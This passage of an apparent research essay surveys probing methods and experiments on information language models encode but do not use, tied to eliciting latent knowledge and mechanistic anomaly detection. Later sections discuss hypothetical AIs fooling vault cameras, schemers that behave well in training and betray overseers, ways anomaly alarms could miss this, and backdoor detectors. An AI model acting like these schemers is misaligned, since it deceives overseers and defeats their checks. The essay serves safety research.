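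Pimentel and colleagues objected that selectivity penalizes memorization, although memorizing words is part of knowing a language. They also rejected the distinction between a representation that contains grammar and a probe that has learned it. They argued that the two are the same if the aim is to measure Shannon information, and that researchers should then use the best probe they can train. But this argument assumes a measure that ignores the effort of extracting information, and ignoring effort is what makes the definition of knowledge fail. They called for a rigorous account of how easily a probe can extract information, and acknowledged that they did not have one.

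The accuracy of a probe on random tags also depends on the representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that got 74.48% of random tags right, 19.80 points below its score on real tags. It therefore looked like the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. In Hewitt and Liang's results, the linear probe got 96.6% of real tags right on ELMo's second layer, slightly less than on the first. Its selectivity on the second layer was 31.4 points, so it got about 65% of random tags right there, compared with 71% on the first layer. This may be because individual words are easier to identify from the first layer.

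Recent work adapts the control to the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will succeed when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps the link between position and success but removes any other pattern. All 50 main probes beat this control. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, the average margin was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

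Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much a model takes in from its training examples. For each example, they record the model's loss just before it trains on that example and subtract the average loss of the finished model on new examples. The sum of these differences is the excess description length:

EDL = Σ (loss on example *i* before training on it − final loss on new examples)

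Suppose the predictor starts by giving theft a probability of 10% every night, for an average loss of 0.47 bits per night. If it needs 20 labeled nights to learn to read *n*, improves only at the end and then makes no mistakes, its total loss is about 9 bits. Without *n*, it might need 1,000 nights to learn to interpret the door log, for a total loss of about 470 bits. Measuring total loss addresses a weakness of L-knowledge, which does not measure how hard it is for a real learning method to find a reader.

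A low total is ambiguous, though. If the predictor encrypts its note and training never produces a way to decode it, the loss stays at 0.47 bits and the total is about zero. Donoway and colleagues also get a total near zero for random labels, which give a model nothing general to learn. An investigator therefore has to check that the final loss has fallen.

Donoway and colleagues report a large gap between drawing out an existing ability and teaching a new one with fine-tuning methods that train only a small set of added parameters. These methods began to do clearly worse than full fine-tuning at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter when the model already had the ability, but only above about 1 bit when the training had to teach it. Teaching a model a skill such as multiplication beforehand moved a related task from the higher range to the lower one.

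Setting a limit on training within this gap may not reliably separate facts the model already knew from facts it was just taught, because some facts take little training to teach. If one entry in the door log always showed a broken lock on theft nights, a predictor could learn to report thefts after a few examples without ever having worked out that there was a theft. The amount of training needed also depends on the training algorithm. Donoway and colleagues warn that their measure does not capture "knowledge" in any philosophical sense.

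A better test of *n* would keep the labels and the training method fixed and change the predictor. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomizing the representation is equivalent to randomizing the labels, so an investigator could use *n* as the control by filling it with random values and training the same reader again. If the number of bits rises from 9 to 470, the reader did not have to learn to interpret the door log when it had the original note. The result would be the same whether or not the predictor's own forecasts depended on *n*.

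## Experiments on information that models encode but do not use

The copying predictor is small enough for anyone to check that nothing reads its note *n*. In a trained network with millions or billions of weights, an experimenter needs evidence that the activations contain some piece of information and that the model's outputs do not depend on it. Probes have made the first claim easy to test. The second is much harder to show, because an experimenter can measure only some outputs, on some inputs, after particular changes to the network.

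### Grammar that the task did not need

Researchers have often taken a high probe score as a sign that a model uses the probed property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this assumption on networks that decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. In ordinary training data for this task, the tense of the main verb varies and could help with the decision. The researchers kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 out of 393,000, so tense alone could not help a network choose between answers. They built similar sets in which every subject, or every direct object, was singular.

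The researchers trained each kind of network on a restricted set and on an equally large sample of the ordinary data, then trained probes to read the property from the network's representations of new sentences. Guessing would score 50%. For a recurrent network that averages its states over all the words in a sentence, the tense probe scored 82.9% after ordinary training and 82.8% after training on past-tense pairs alone. Across all the networks and properties, probe accuracy never differed by more than 2.6 points between the two kinds of training. The probes could not succeed just by memorizing verbs or nouns, because the target words in their test sentences did not appear in their training sentences.

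Much of this information came from an earlier task, in which a different program had learned the networks' starting word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) from other text. When the averaging network started with random vectors instead and was trained on the full ordinary data, the tense probe's score fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. In artificial tasks, though, networks still encoded properties well above chance even when those properties were random noise with respect to the task.

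A high probe score therefore does not show that the training task needed a property. But the experiment doesn't show that the networks ignored tense either. Training a network only on past-tense verbs does not teach it to disregard tense, so a present-tense sentence might well change its decision. Testing this would require altering the tense information inside the network and checking whether the output changes.

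### Taking the information out

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) took BERT's representation of each word just before the word-prediction layer, removed one grammatical property from it, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

Their method of removal trains a linear probe for the property and flattens the representation along the directions that the probe reads. It then trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats the process until no probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Deleting directions can do damage whatever they contain, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. (All figures in the table are percentages.)

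| Property | Guessing the most common label | Probe accuracy | Words right without the property | Words right without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role (such as subject) | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (such as person) | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
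| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probes identified phrase boundaries about 25 points more accurately than guessing, yet BERT predicted words very slightly better after this information was removed. The probes were only a little more accurate on broad part of speech, but removing it lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 32 points. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was close to zero (absolute value about 0.09), although six properties are too few to measure a correlation well.

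The large losses are hard to interpret. The researchers had to delete 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's representation to remove grammatical role, and deleting as many random directions did nearly as much harm. They also gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained the layers that follow the deletion. Accuracy returned to at least 92.7% for the other five properties but only to 73.8% for grammatical role, which means that deleting grammatical role had also removed other information.

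A null result, such as the one for phrase boundaries, can mislead in other ways. The model may hold a second copy of the information, as in the version of the predictor that keeps both *n* and *n′*. Elazar and colleagues' method handles this better than a single ablation, because it trains each new probe on what remains after the previous removal. At this late stage, BERT also predicts a word from that word's representation alone, so copies in other words' representations can't make up for the loss, though a copy that no linear probe can read might. Elazar and colleagues suggest another explanation, that BERT may have used the phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer uses them by this point.

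The result also depends on the inputs. In the test above, BERT could see the word it had to predict, but in its original training that word was usually hidden. With the word hidden, BERT starts at 57.7% accuracy. Removing information about where phrases start then lowers accuracy by 0.8 points, and removing information about where they end lowers it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. These small effects suggest that BERT does use phrase boundaries a little when it has to work out a missing word.

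### Answers that a model ranks first and never gives

More recent work has looked for facts that language models hold but fail to state. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact by how well some scoring method separates right answers from wrong ones. Take a question, a set of plausible answers and a function *S* that uses the model to score each answer. The degree of knowledge is

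*K* = share of all (right, wrong) pairs in which *S*(right) > *S*(wrong)

If *K* is 1, every right answer scores above every wrong one, which the researchers call full knowledge. An external scoring function may use only the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs, while an internal one may also use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal function gives a higher average *K* than every external function, by a statistically reliable margin.

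The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, used another language model to grade them, and added the correct answer if it was not among them. Their internal function was a linear probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones on about 2,000 other questions. Two of their external functions used the probability of generating the answer, one with a correction for its length and one without. For the third, they asked the model whether the answer was correct and used the probability it assigned to "True".

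One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma usually answered "BMW". The example included six answers, of which two were right ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, making eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer had the higher probability of being generated in 3 of the 8 pairs, the higher probability of "True" in 5, and the higher probe score in all 8.

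The probe outperformed the best external function for every model and every type of question, by an average of 40%. This figure is relative, so a rise in *K* from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the model never produced the right answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong answer once it was added to the list. The figure was 7.2% under stricter conditions, which also required the model to give the right answer a probability below 1%. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the sample had always included the right answer.

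This is good evidence that a probe can get more out of these models than their ordinary answers show, but weaker evidence that the models store answers they don't use. The probe reads the activations after the model has processed both the question and a candidate answer, so the model may only be recognizing the right answer, as people recognize many names they could not have recalled. When Gemma is composing its own answer about the B58, its activations may not point to "Volvo Buses" at all. Unlike the external functions, the probe was also trained on the same four types of question, so it may have learned something about what right answers to them look like.

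Some of the hidden information does reach the output when someone asks Llama to check an answer instead of giving one. The probability of "True" was the best external function in every test and is why Llama's gap is so small. Gekhman and colleagues tried three external functions, but their definition requires the probe to beat every possible one, so a better question might narrow the gap further. They also did not change the information the probe reads to see whether any output depends on it.

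### Models that answer Bob wrongly

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to give wrong answers, so they knew in advance when the output would differ from the truth. They fine-tuned eight language models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which produced 96 models. Each one learned to answer correctly if the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to follow an erroneous rule if the name was Bob. For addition, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. Shown "38 + 25 = 63", the model should answer "True" for Alice and "False" for Bob. Shown "38 + 25 = 73", it should answer "False" for Alice and "True" for Bob.

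The researchers trained linear probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. When Alice is in the prompt, the model's output matches the truth, so a probe that works on those prompts may have learned to detect either the truth or what the model is about to say. The same ambiguity makes it hard to train an honest reporter. Testing on prompts with Bob distinguishes the two kinds of probe because they give different answers there.

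The researchers measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. They used a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers as a floor and one trained on the right answers in Alice's prompts as a ceiling. The best method scored 89% of the way from the floor to the ceiling. In a harder test, they trained the probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The floor was 0.53, the ceiling was 0.87, and the best probe scored 0.79, or about 75% of the way up.

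Probes on the middle layers usually matched the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's wrong answer. The later layers still encoded the correct answer, however. A probe trained on right answers within Bob's prompts did almost as well on the final layer (0.862) as a similar probe did for Alice (0.867).

Whether a model uses the truth when it answers Bob depends on the rule for his answers. In the addition task, the model must work out something about the correct sum to give the required wrong answer. In a task about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never". A model can follow that rule without knowing the right answer, so it might not use the truth there. But the same model does use the truth whenever the prompt mentions Alice. If the explained set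 includes her prompts, the truth helps to explain the model's behavior, and the model knows it under the explanation-based definition.

A simple detector can also distinguish the two routes to an answer. When fitted only to probe readings from Alice's easy questions, the best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95.

### What steering can establish

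Mallen and colleagues also tried to change the models' answers by steering, which means pushing the activations along a chosen direction. For a state *h*, an average state *μ* and a probe direction *w* of length 1, they replaced the state with

*h′* = *h* − 2⟨*h* − *μ*, *w*⟩*w*

The term in angle brackets measures how far the state lies from the average along *w*. Subtracting it twice moves the state the same distance to the other side of the average, so a strong reading of "true" becomes an equally strong reading of "false". They then checked how well the answers to Bob still followed his rule.

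One direction they tried ran from the average activations for false statements to the average for true ones. Reversing the state along this direction changed the answers far more than reversing it along the directions from logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a probe, although both kinds of probe distinguished true statements from false ones well. In the middle layers, where the probes transferred best, even the direction between the averages had a fairly small effect. In early layers, reversing the state along any of the directions made the answers close to random. The researchers attributed this to the reversal creating states unlike any the model normally produces, so the results from early layers are weak evidence about what the model uses.

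A successful push shows that a direction can affect the output, but the model may not normally use the information that the probe reads there. In the copying predictor, let *b* be the brightness of the first frame, 1 if the light is on and 0 if it is off, and suppose that a probe detects thefts by computing *n* + 0.2*b*. The probe is always right, because the result is at most 0.2 on nights without a theft and at least 1 on nights with one. If an experimenter subtracts five times the probe's weights from the state, *n* falls by 5, *b* falls by 1, and the forecast for a lit night turns black. Only the change in *b* affects the forecast, but the result could be mistaken for evidence that the model uses *n*, its record of the theft.

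Copying values from another real run is safer than pushing, because the model itself produced each inserted value. This mistake is still possible, though, because the copied part may include something like *b* along with *n*. A good test should change as little as possible besides the information being tested.

### Tracking a hidden process

Two studies from 2026 combine probes with this kind of copying. Both use hidden Markov models, which produce a sequence of symbols from a changing state that an observer cannot see. For example, someone might toss a coin repeatedly and occasionally switch in secret between a fair coin and one that lands heads 90% of the time. An observer who thinks both coins are equally likely and then sees heads should raise the probability of the biased coin to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25), or about 64%. The observer's probabilities for all the hidden states make up a belief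 state. An ideal predictor that knows how the process works can forecast the next toss using only the belief state.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 such processes. None of the models had been trained for this task. Linear probes could read the correct belief state from the activations, and at the best layer they explained between 83% and 99% of its variation, depending on the model and the process. Probes trained on shuffled belief states explained almost none.

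A belief state often contains more information than the next prediction requires. Two hidden states can make the same next letter equally likely but lead to different letters later. For such processes, the probes recovered more about the belief state than the next letter's probabilities could account for, by roughly the amount that theory predicts. The extra information is irrelevant to predicting the next letter but helps predict later ones.

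Balcells and colleagues also trained a tuned lens for each layer, which is a linear map from the layer's activations to a prediction of the next letter. For most combinations of model and process, these predictions were closer to the true probabilities than the model's final predictions were. The activations therefore contained predictive information that the output reflected only partly.

The models still seem to use the belief state. When the researchers patched or steered the part of the activations that the probe reads toward the appropriate belief state, the models predicted about as well as before. When they put in an unrelated belief state, the predictions became much worse. But the models seem to lose some of the information's precision, as if a predictor calculated the chance of a theft to three decimal places and rounded it before making a forecast. The lenses also had an advantage,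 because the researchers trained them on the true probabilities of the specific process being tested, while a model's output layer has to work for every kind of text.

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared what they could decode with what had a causal effect at each layer of the language model Qwen 3 1.7B. They took pairs of sequences that implied different beliefs. While the model processed one sequence, they inserted information from the other at a single layer and position, and counted how often the model's top prediction became the one that the inserted belief implied. They inserted the whole activation, only the part of it along the few directions in which activations vary most, or the smallest change that would switch a probe's output to the other belief.

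The main comparison used two kinds of process. In one, the latest symbol nearly reveals the hidden state. In the other, the symbols are noisy and the state changes slowly, so a good predictor has to combine evidence from a long history. For both kinds, all three insertions could redirect the model's predictions at some layers. But in the first three layers, for the long-history process, the insertions failed although the probe read the belief state well, and even replacing the whole activation did not redirect the predictions.

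Dai and colleagues conclude that later computation bypasses the information in those layers. A likely reason is duplication, since the insertion changes one position in the sequence and later layers can still recompute the original belief from the earlier positions. If so, changing all the positions together might change the prediction.

The contrast was sharper for a simpler quantity, the bigram prediction, which forecasts the next symbol from the current one alone. Probes decoded it easily for both kinds of process. Inserting a different bigram prediction had almost no effect on the output for the process that needs a long history, but when the latest symbol nearly reveals the state, it redirected the output almost as well as inserting the ideal belief. The second result makes the first more convincing, because it shows that the method can detect when a model uses the information.

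It is less clear that the model computed a bigram prediction for the harder process at all. Within a single process, the true bigram prediction depends only on the current symbol, so a linear probe can learn which prediction goes with each symbol and needs only the symbol from the activations. The model may therefore have encoded the symbol without computing the prediction.

Dai and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B, a small language model that predicts these sequences poorly. A probe could read the ideal belief from its activations, but no insertion made its output follow that belief, even when the insertion replaced the whole activation. Replacing the whole activation at the last layer would reproduce the model's own output on the other sequence. If the insertion fails there too, the model doesn't turn the belief into the right prediction even without intervention, which is consistent with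 its poor accuracy. This may be the closest of these results to the note of the theft, at least for predicting the next symbol.

### Later answers and earlier states

All of the probes above read activations. Other studies infer a hidden state from a model's answers to questions about it, and Shkolnikov (2026) argues in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that this inference often fails. Suppose someone asks a language model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". A few turns later the person asks for the number, and the model answers "7". This answer does not show that the model had already chosen 7 when it replied "DONE".

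But the model's state depends only on the text so far. If an experimenter removes all randomness until the final question, every run reaches that question in the same state. If the last answer is random, some runs may still end in 7 and others in 4. That difference arises only when the model picks its answer, so the runs can't have held different secret choices beforehand. Removing the randomness from the last answer as well doesn't show that the model chose earlier, because the question adds new text, which changes the state before the model replies. Shkolnikov calls the mistake "deferred commitment" and applies it to a study in which a model's secret concept seemed to drift over a conversation. Each new question may have produced a new preference, with no earlier belief to change.

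The argument shows that a later answer does not prove an earlier hidden state, but it leaves open the possibility that there was one. A model could, for example, strongly favor 7 from the start. Shkolnikov accepts that probes and interventions can supply better evidence.

The quirky models meet this standard fairly well. The best probe for them read the activations after the researchers had added each possible answer to the prompt, but an ordinary probe at the end of the prompt, before any answer, still recovered 81% of the gap. The "hidden knowledge" result is more open to doubt, because its probe always reads a state that a candidate answer has helped create. But bad luck in sampling can't explain that result, since the strict count included only right answers that the model gave a probability below 1%.

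### How much of this information is unused everywhere

None of the six experimental studies shows that a piece of information is unused on every output. Elazar and colleagues and Dai and colleagues report interventions that had little or no effect on the output they measured. In both studies, the same kind of information did affect predictions under other conditions. Phrase boundaries mattered slightly when BERT could not see the word, and bigram predictions mattered when the latest symbol nearly revealed the hidden state. The exception is OLMo, for which Dai and colleagues measured only the next symbol.

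The other four experiments do not show that a model fails to use information it encodes, even for the output they measured. The quirky models use the truth to answer for Alice and may need part of it to answer for Bob. Ravichander and colleagues show only that a task did not require a property. Gekhman and colleagues show that a probe ranks answers better than three output measures do. Balcells and colleagues show that an output expresses only some of what the activations contain.

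An exact counterpart of *n* would be hard to confirm in a large network even if it were common. An experimenter would have to show that the information affects no word's probability on any prompt, or trace every path from the information to the output. Elazar and colleagues measured how far each deletion shifted BERT's probabilities for all words, not just its top prediction. With the word visible, deleting phrase boundaries shifted them by 0.01 on their scale, no more than deleting random directions did. With the word hidden, the shifts were 0.06 for the starts of phrases and 0.13 for the ends, about three times as large as for random directions.

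## Whether an unused note of a theft is a safety problem

The note *n* does not affect what the copying predictor does, so it can matter for safety only because someone could have acted on it and nobody did. Demski distinguishes two ways a fact known to an AI but not to its overseers can lead to disaster.

In malign use of latent knowledge, the AI exploits the fact. Demski imagines a vault AI that finds an undetectable way to launch itself into space with the diamond. The sensors show nothing wrong, but anyone who goes to fetch the diamond finds an empty building. In malign negligence, the AI ignores the fact. For example, a burglar steals the diamond using a sensor trick that nobody can detect. The AI understands the theft but does nothing because it doesn't affect its reward.

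The copying predictor could contribute to negligence. Suppose it also receives the vault's planned actions and computes *n* for each plan. Tonight *n* is 1 if the vault leaves a side door unbolted and 0 if it bolts the door, but the forecast shows a diamond either way. If bolting the door uses a little electricity and the search procedure ranks plans that use less electricity higher, the door stays unbolted.

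Calling this negligence requires saying what the system could have taken into account, and Demski suggests using L-knowledge to decide that. If the system L-knows a fact, a similar version of it exists that acts on the fact, and overseers can use the reporter's answers to reward that version. In the vault, that version would need only one extra rule, to reject any plan for which *n* is 1. Without L-knowledge, such a version would take too much computation to run or be too hard to find.

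### Why a plan to fool the camera needs the fact

Demski found malign use more concerning in some ways, and the use view handles this danger best. To forecast accurately what a fooled camera will show, a predictor has to take the trick into account. The trick is therefore part of the explanation for the forecast, so on the use view the predictor knows about it.

Suppose the search procedure considers 1,000 plans. In 970 of them a thief leaves an empty pedestal, in 10 the vault protects the diamond, and in 20 a perfect fake replaces it. An accurate predictor rules out the 970, so a random choice among the remaining 30 picks a fake 67% of the time, compared with 2% for a random choice among all 1,000. The copying predictor forecasts a diamond for every plan, so it gives the search no reason to favor the fakes, and the search would usually pick a plan that leaves the pedestal visibly empty.

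The Fermat test illustrates a gap in this argument. If a predictor used the same computation to approve honest and deceptive plans, the search would favor deceptive plans even though nothing in the predictor marked them as deceptive.

Demski calls the knowledge behind malign use planning-knowledge. A system has planning-knowledge of X if it can make plans that importantly rely on X. Roughly, it would act differently if X were different, presumably to achieve similar ends. For example, a vault has planning-knowledge of a thief's route if it locks the skylight when the thief is coming over the roof and floods the tunnel when the thief is coming from below.

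He conjectures that planning-knowledge implies L-knowledge for some fairly low *L*. If so, a reporter that uncovers all of a system's L-knowledge would also uncover every fact the system could exploit in a plan. The conjecture is plausible in simple cases because the action reveals the fact. For example, if the vault locks the skylight, a short program can infer that the thief is on the roof. The inference is harder if the plan consists of millions of motor commands that depend on thousands of facts at once. A plan can also rely on an imperfect estimate, which L-knowledge excludes.

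The copying predictor, by contrast, has L-knowledge of the theft but no planning-knowledge, because nobody's plans depend on *n*. It also isn't deceiving anyone. Demski suggested that to deceive someone, a system must know that a similar version of itself could tell the truth. This requires the system to know what it knows, so he thought ruling out deception might be easier than eliciting everything a system has L-knowledge of. He had no formal definition of this stricter kind of knowledge.

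### What the alarm does on a theft night

The Alignment Research Center wants its alarm to check whether the usual explanation of a prediction still applies. On the night of a theft, the copying rule still explains the forecast completely, so the alarm stays silent. It stays silent even if no thief came during training and the predictor is computing *n* = 1 for the first time.

The alarm is working as intended here, because the center is looking for inputs that a model handles unusually. It notes that a model may handle even a very unusual input normally.

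The result raises a difficulty for another of the center's suggestions. The center proposed that if a robber acts and the diamond still appears on camera for the normal reason, one could define the action as "not stealing the diamond". This works if the normal reason involves the diamond staying in place. But for the copying predictor, the normal reason involves only the first frame, so the definition would classify a completed theft as not stealing.

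A predictor that copies the last frame from every camera can reproduce a safe-looking diamond as long as nothing visible changes. This is true even though, as the center emphasizes, a safe-looking diamond is a very specific pattern, with millions of pixels, consistent views from several cameras and a stable appearance over time. The specificity of the pattern therefore doesn't show that a realistic predictor would be less crude. Copying becomes inadequate only when the training set includes episodes in which things move, break or disappear.

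The alarm does respond if the predictor starts to use the note. In the version with a red tag, a theft on a lit, tagged night makes the forecast black, although the copying rule implies a diamond. The usual explanation fails, and a detector that checks every forecast would sound the alarm. Someone who cares only about malign use may think this is early enough. After such an alarm, the center plans to shut the system down and retrain it on the case that caused the alarm. It concedes that this may not be enough if even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or if nobody can supervise such cases properly.

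### Reasons to want the note anyway

A thief endangers the diamond whether or not the predictor is dangerous. Christiano and colleagues say they mainly care about what caused a scene in which people look safe, such as whether the camera is pointed at a moving picture or the people are actors trained to seem happy. They don't need the reporter to describe what happened in such a case, and would even accept the answer that the scene looks normal by chance, as long as the reporter doesn't give the ordinary explanation. A reporter that reads *n* could meet this standard with a single bit.

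Overseers can connect *n* to a siren without deciding whether the predictor knows anything. But in a large network, they have to find the note first. If they find it by training a probe on labeled thefts, they could also use those labels to train their own detector on the door log. The note helps most when the raw data is hard to interpret and the predictor has already interpreted it.

Flint's robot vacuum cleaner, with its unused model of human psychology, is more worrying because such a model could help with many different plans, while *n* records only whether there was a theft on a particular night. Flint connected his example to the practical problem of deception by trained systems.

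It would also be strange for training to produce such a model for no purpose. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a weight only according to its effect on the loss, so it doesn't push a network to compute something that affects no output. If overseers find an accurate note that seems unused, they should therefore suspect that some output they haven't examined depends on it. The note may instead be left over from earlier training, like the information about verb tense that came with ready-made word vectors. The possibility of a hidden use is a good reason to investigate the note, but it doesn't show that an unused note is knowledge.

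An unused note can also become dangerous if developers later change the system. Suppose they train the vault AI to write nightly reports and reward it when the owner has no complaints. If *n* is already available, the AI only has to learn to connect it to the reports to know which nights to describe carefully. An overseer who had dismissed *n* as unused would have missed an early warning.

### The price of a generous definition

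The extra answers that come with a generous definition may be harmless, as Demski argues, but finding them takes computation. A blind search for every reading program up to a total of 54 on his scale takes roughly 2⁵⁴ steps, or about 18 quadrillion. Raising the limit by 20 multiplies the work by about a million. Practical methods are much faster but aren't guaranteed to find every program within the limit.

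Looking for explanations has the same problem. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* calls finding sufficiently specific explanations the natural candidate for the main technical risk in its plan, because there is no simple reason to expect this to be tractable.

False alarms are also a problem. Suppose a detector catches 90% of thefts and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary nights. If a theft happens on one night in 1,000, only about one alarm in 57 is real, and guards might soon stop responding.

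In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, the former ARC researcher expects new ways of protecting the diamond to cause frequent false alarms. Others at ARC agreed that the alarm would probably sound in an extreme case, such as a robber attacking with tiny robots and the vault AI building its own to shoot them down. The former researcher feared that even a slightly different drilling machine would set it off. According to the post, this disagreement may not mean much, since nobody had anything close to a working algorithm.

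ARC often studied a simpler problem with a clear definition of "anomaly". A slow, trusted model and a fast, untrusted one do the same task, and an anomaly is any case where the fast model does something the slow one would not. The detector has to catch these cases without running the slow model. The post expresses doubt that even this is feasible. Its example is a strong chess program whose trusted counterpart searches every possible continuation. The two often choose the same move, but it is hard to see which parts of their computations correspond.

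The simpler problem leaves out the theft note. If the trusted model must also forecast the picture, the copying predictor agrees with it every night, including nights with a theft, so there is no anomaly to find unless the task includes a question about the theft.

Malign use may also escape detection. The post's example is a schemer, a model that behaves well in training only because this helps it gain power later. When it finally betrays its overseers, it is arguably acting for the same reason as always. A narrower definition of the usual reason would catch the betrayal but would also flag many harmless new behaviors. So the alarm could fail even if the use view's safety argument is right that the fact is part of the explanation.

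### Detectors on quirky models

Researchers have built simpler detectors that don't require a theory of explanation. The one Mallen and colleagues tried on their quirky models did well, but every normal prompt in their data contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed by checking whether the name was missing.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the test harder by using 16 names for reliable characters, who answer correctly, and 16 for characters who follow a faulty rule. They trained detectors on easy questions with four of the reliable characters' names, then tested them on hard questions with names the detectors had not seen. For a standard detector on Mistral 7B, the extra names made detection worse or left it no better on every task except modular addition.

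The table gives AUROC scores (0.5 is chance) for four of the ten tasks. Each average covers many detectors, and the best scores overstate performance because the researchers could identify the best detector only after the test.

| Task | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
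| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

Llama had learned to answer differently for the two groups of names on both the population and sentiment tasks, so the detectors' poor results there are real failures. No detector worked for every model and task. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be useful when little is at stake, but high-stakes use probably requires better detectors and tests.

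These detectors might still flag a note that would not set off ARC's alarm. One common method measures how far a model's activations are from their average on trusted data, relative to how much they normally vary. If *n* was 0 on every trusted night, a value of 1 stands out even though nothing uses it. On questions where the correct answer and the faulty rule's answer were the same, this method scored 0.828 for Mistral and 0.750 for Llama, slightly better than on questions where they differed. It can therefore detect a difference without an unusual answer. But the models may have reached the same answer by different routes, as the predictor with the record *r* does.

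*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a related limitation of current methods for breaking activations into meaningful features. These methods can show which features are active, but not which mechanisms are. They would therefore flag *n* even though the model doesn't use it, which would help an overseer who wants to know about every theft but would be a false alarm for one who cares only about what the model uses.

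Johnston and colleagues also tried detectors based on attribution, which estimate how much replacing parts of the model's activations would change its answer. Replacing *n* never changes the forecast, so this kind of detector would miss the theft.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a newer method, which repeatedly makes small changes to a model's weights and records how its loss changes on trusted inputs and on a new one, treating the model's original answer as correct. If the losses rise and fall together, the model probably handles the inputs the same way. The method averaged 0.93 on a standard rating of defenses against backdoors in image models, compared with 0.83 for the next best, and its AUROC on backdoored language models was consistently at least 0.98. These tests don't cover an unused note, because backdoors change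 the model's output.

A small calculation shows what the method might do with one. Let the copying predictor's forecast be *ab* + *cn*, where *b* is the brightness of the first frame, *a* is 1 and *c* is 0. After a small change to the weights, the squared error is (*a* − 1)² on an ordinary lit night and (*a* + *c* − 1)² on a lit theft night. If the changes to *a* and *c* are independent, follow a bell curve around zero and have variances *s*ₐ² and *s*꜀², the correlation between the two errors is

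*s*ₐ² / (*s*ₐ² + *s*꜀²)

If the network has no connection from *n* to the forecast, *c* can't change and the correlation is 1, so the detector finds nothing unusual. If the connection exists but has a weight of zero, equal variances for *a* and *c* give a correlation of 0.5. Keenan and colleagues let weights vary most in directions that barely matter on the trusted inputs. Changing *c* has no effect on nights without a theft, so *c* might vary much more than *a*. If its variance is nine times that of *a*, the correlation falls to 0.1, and the detector would probably flag the theft. It would be responding to a fact that the predictor doesn't use but could start using after a small change to one weight, which is very close to knowledge on the availability view.
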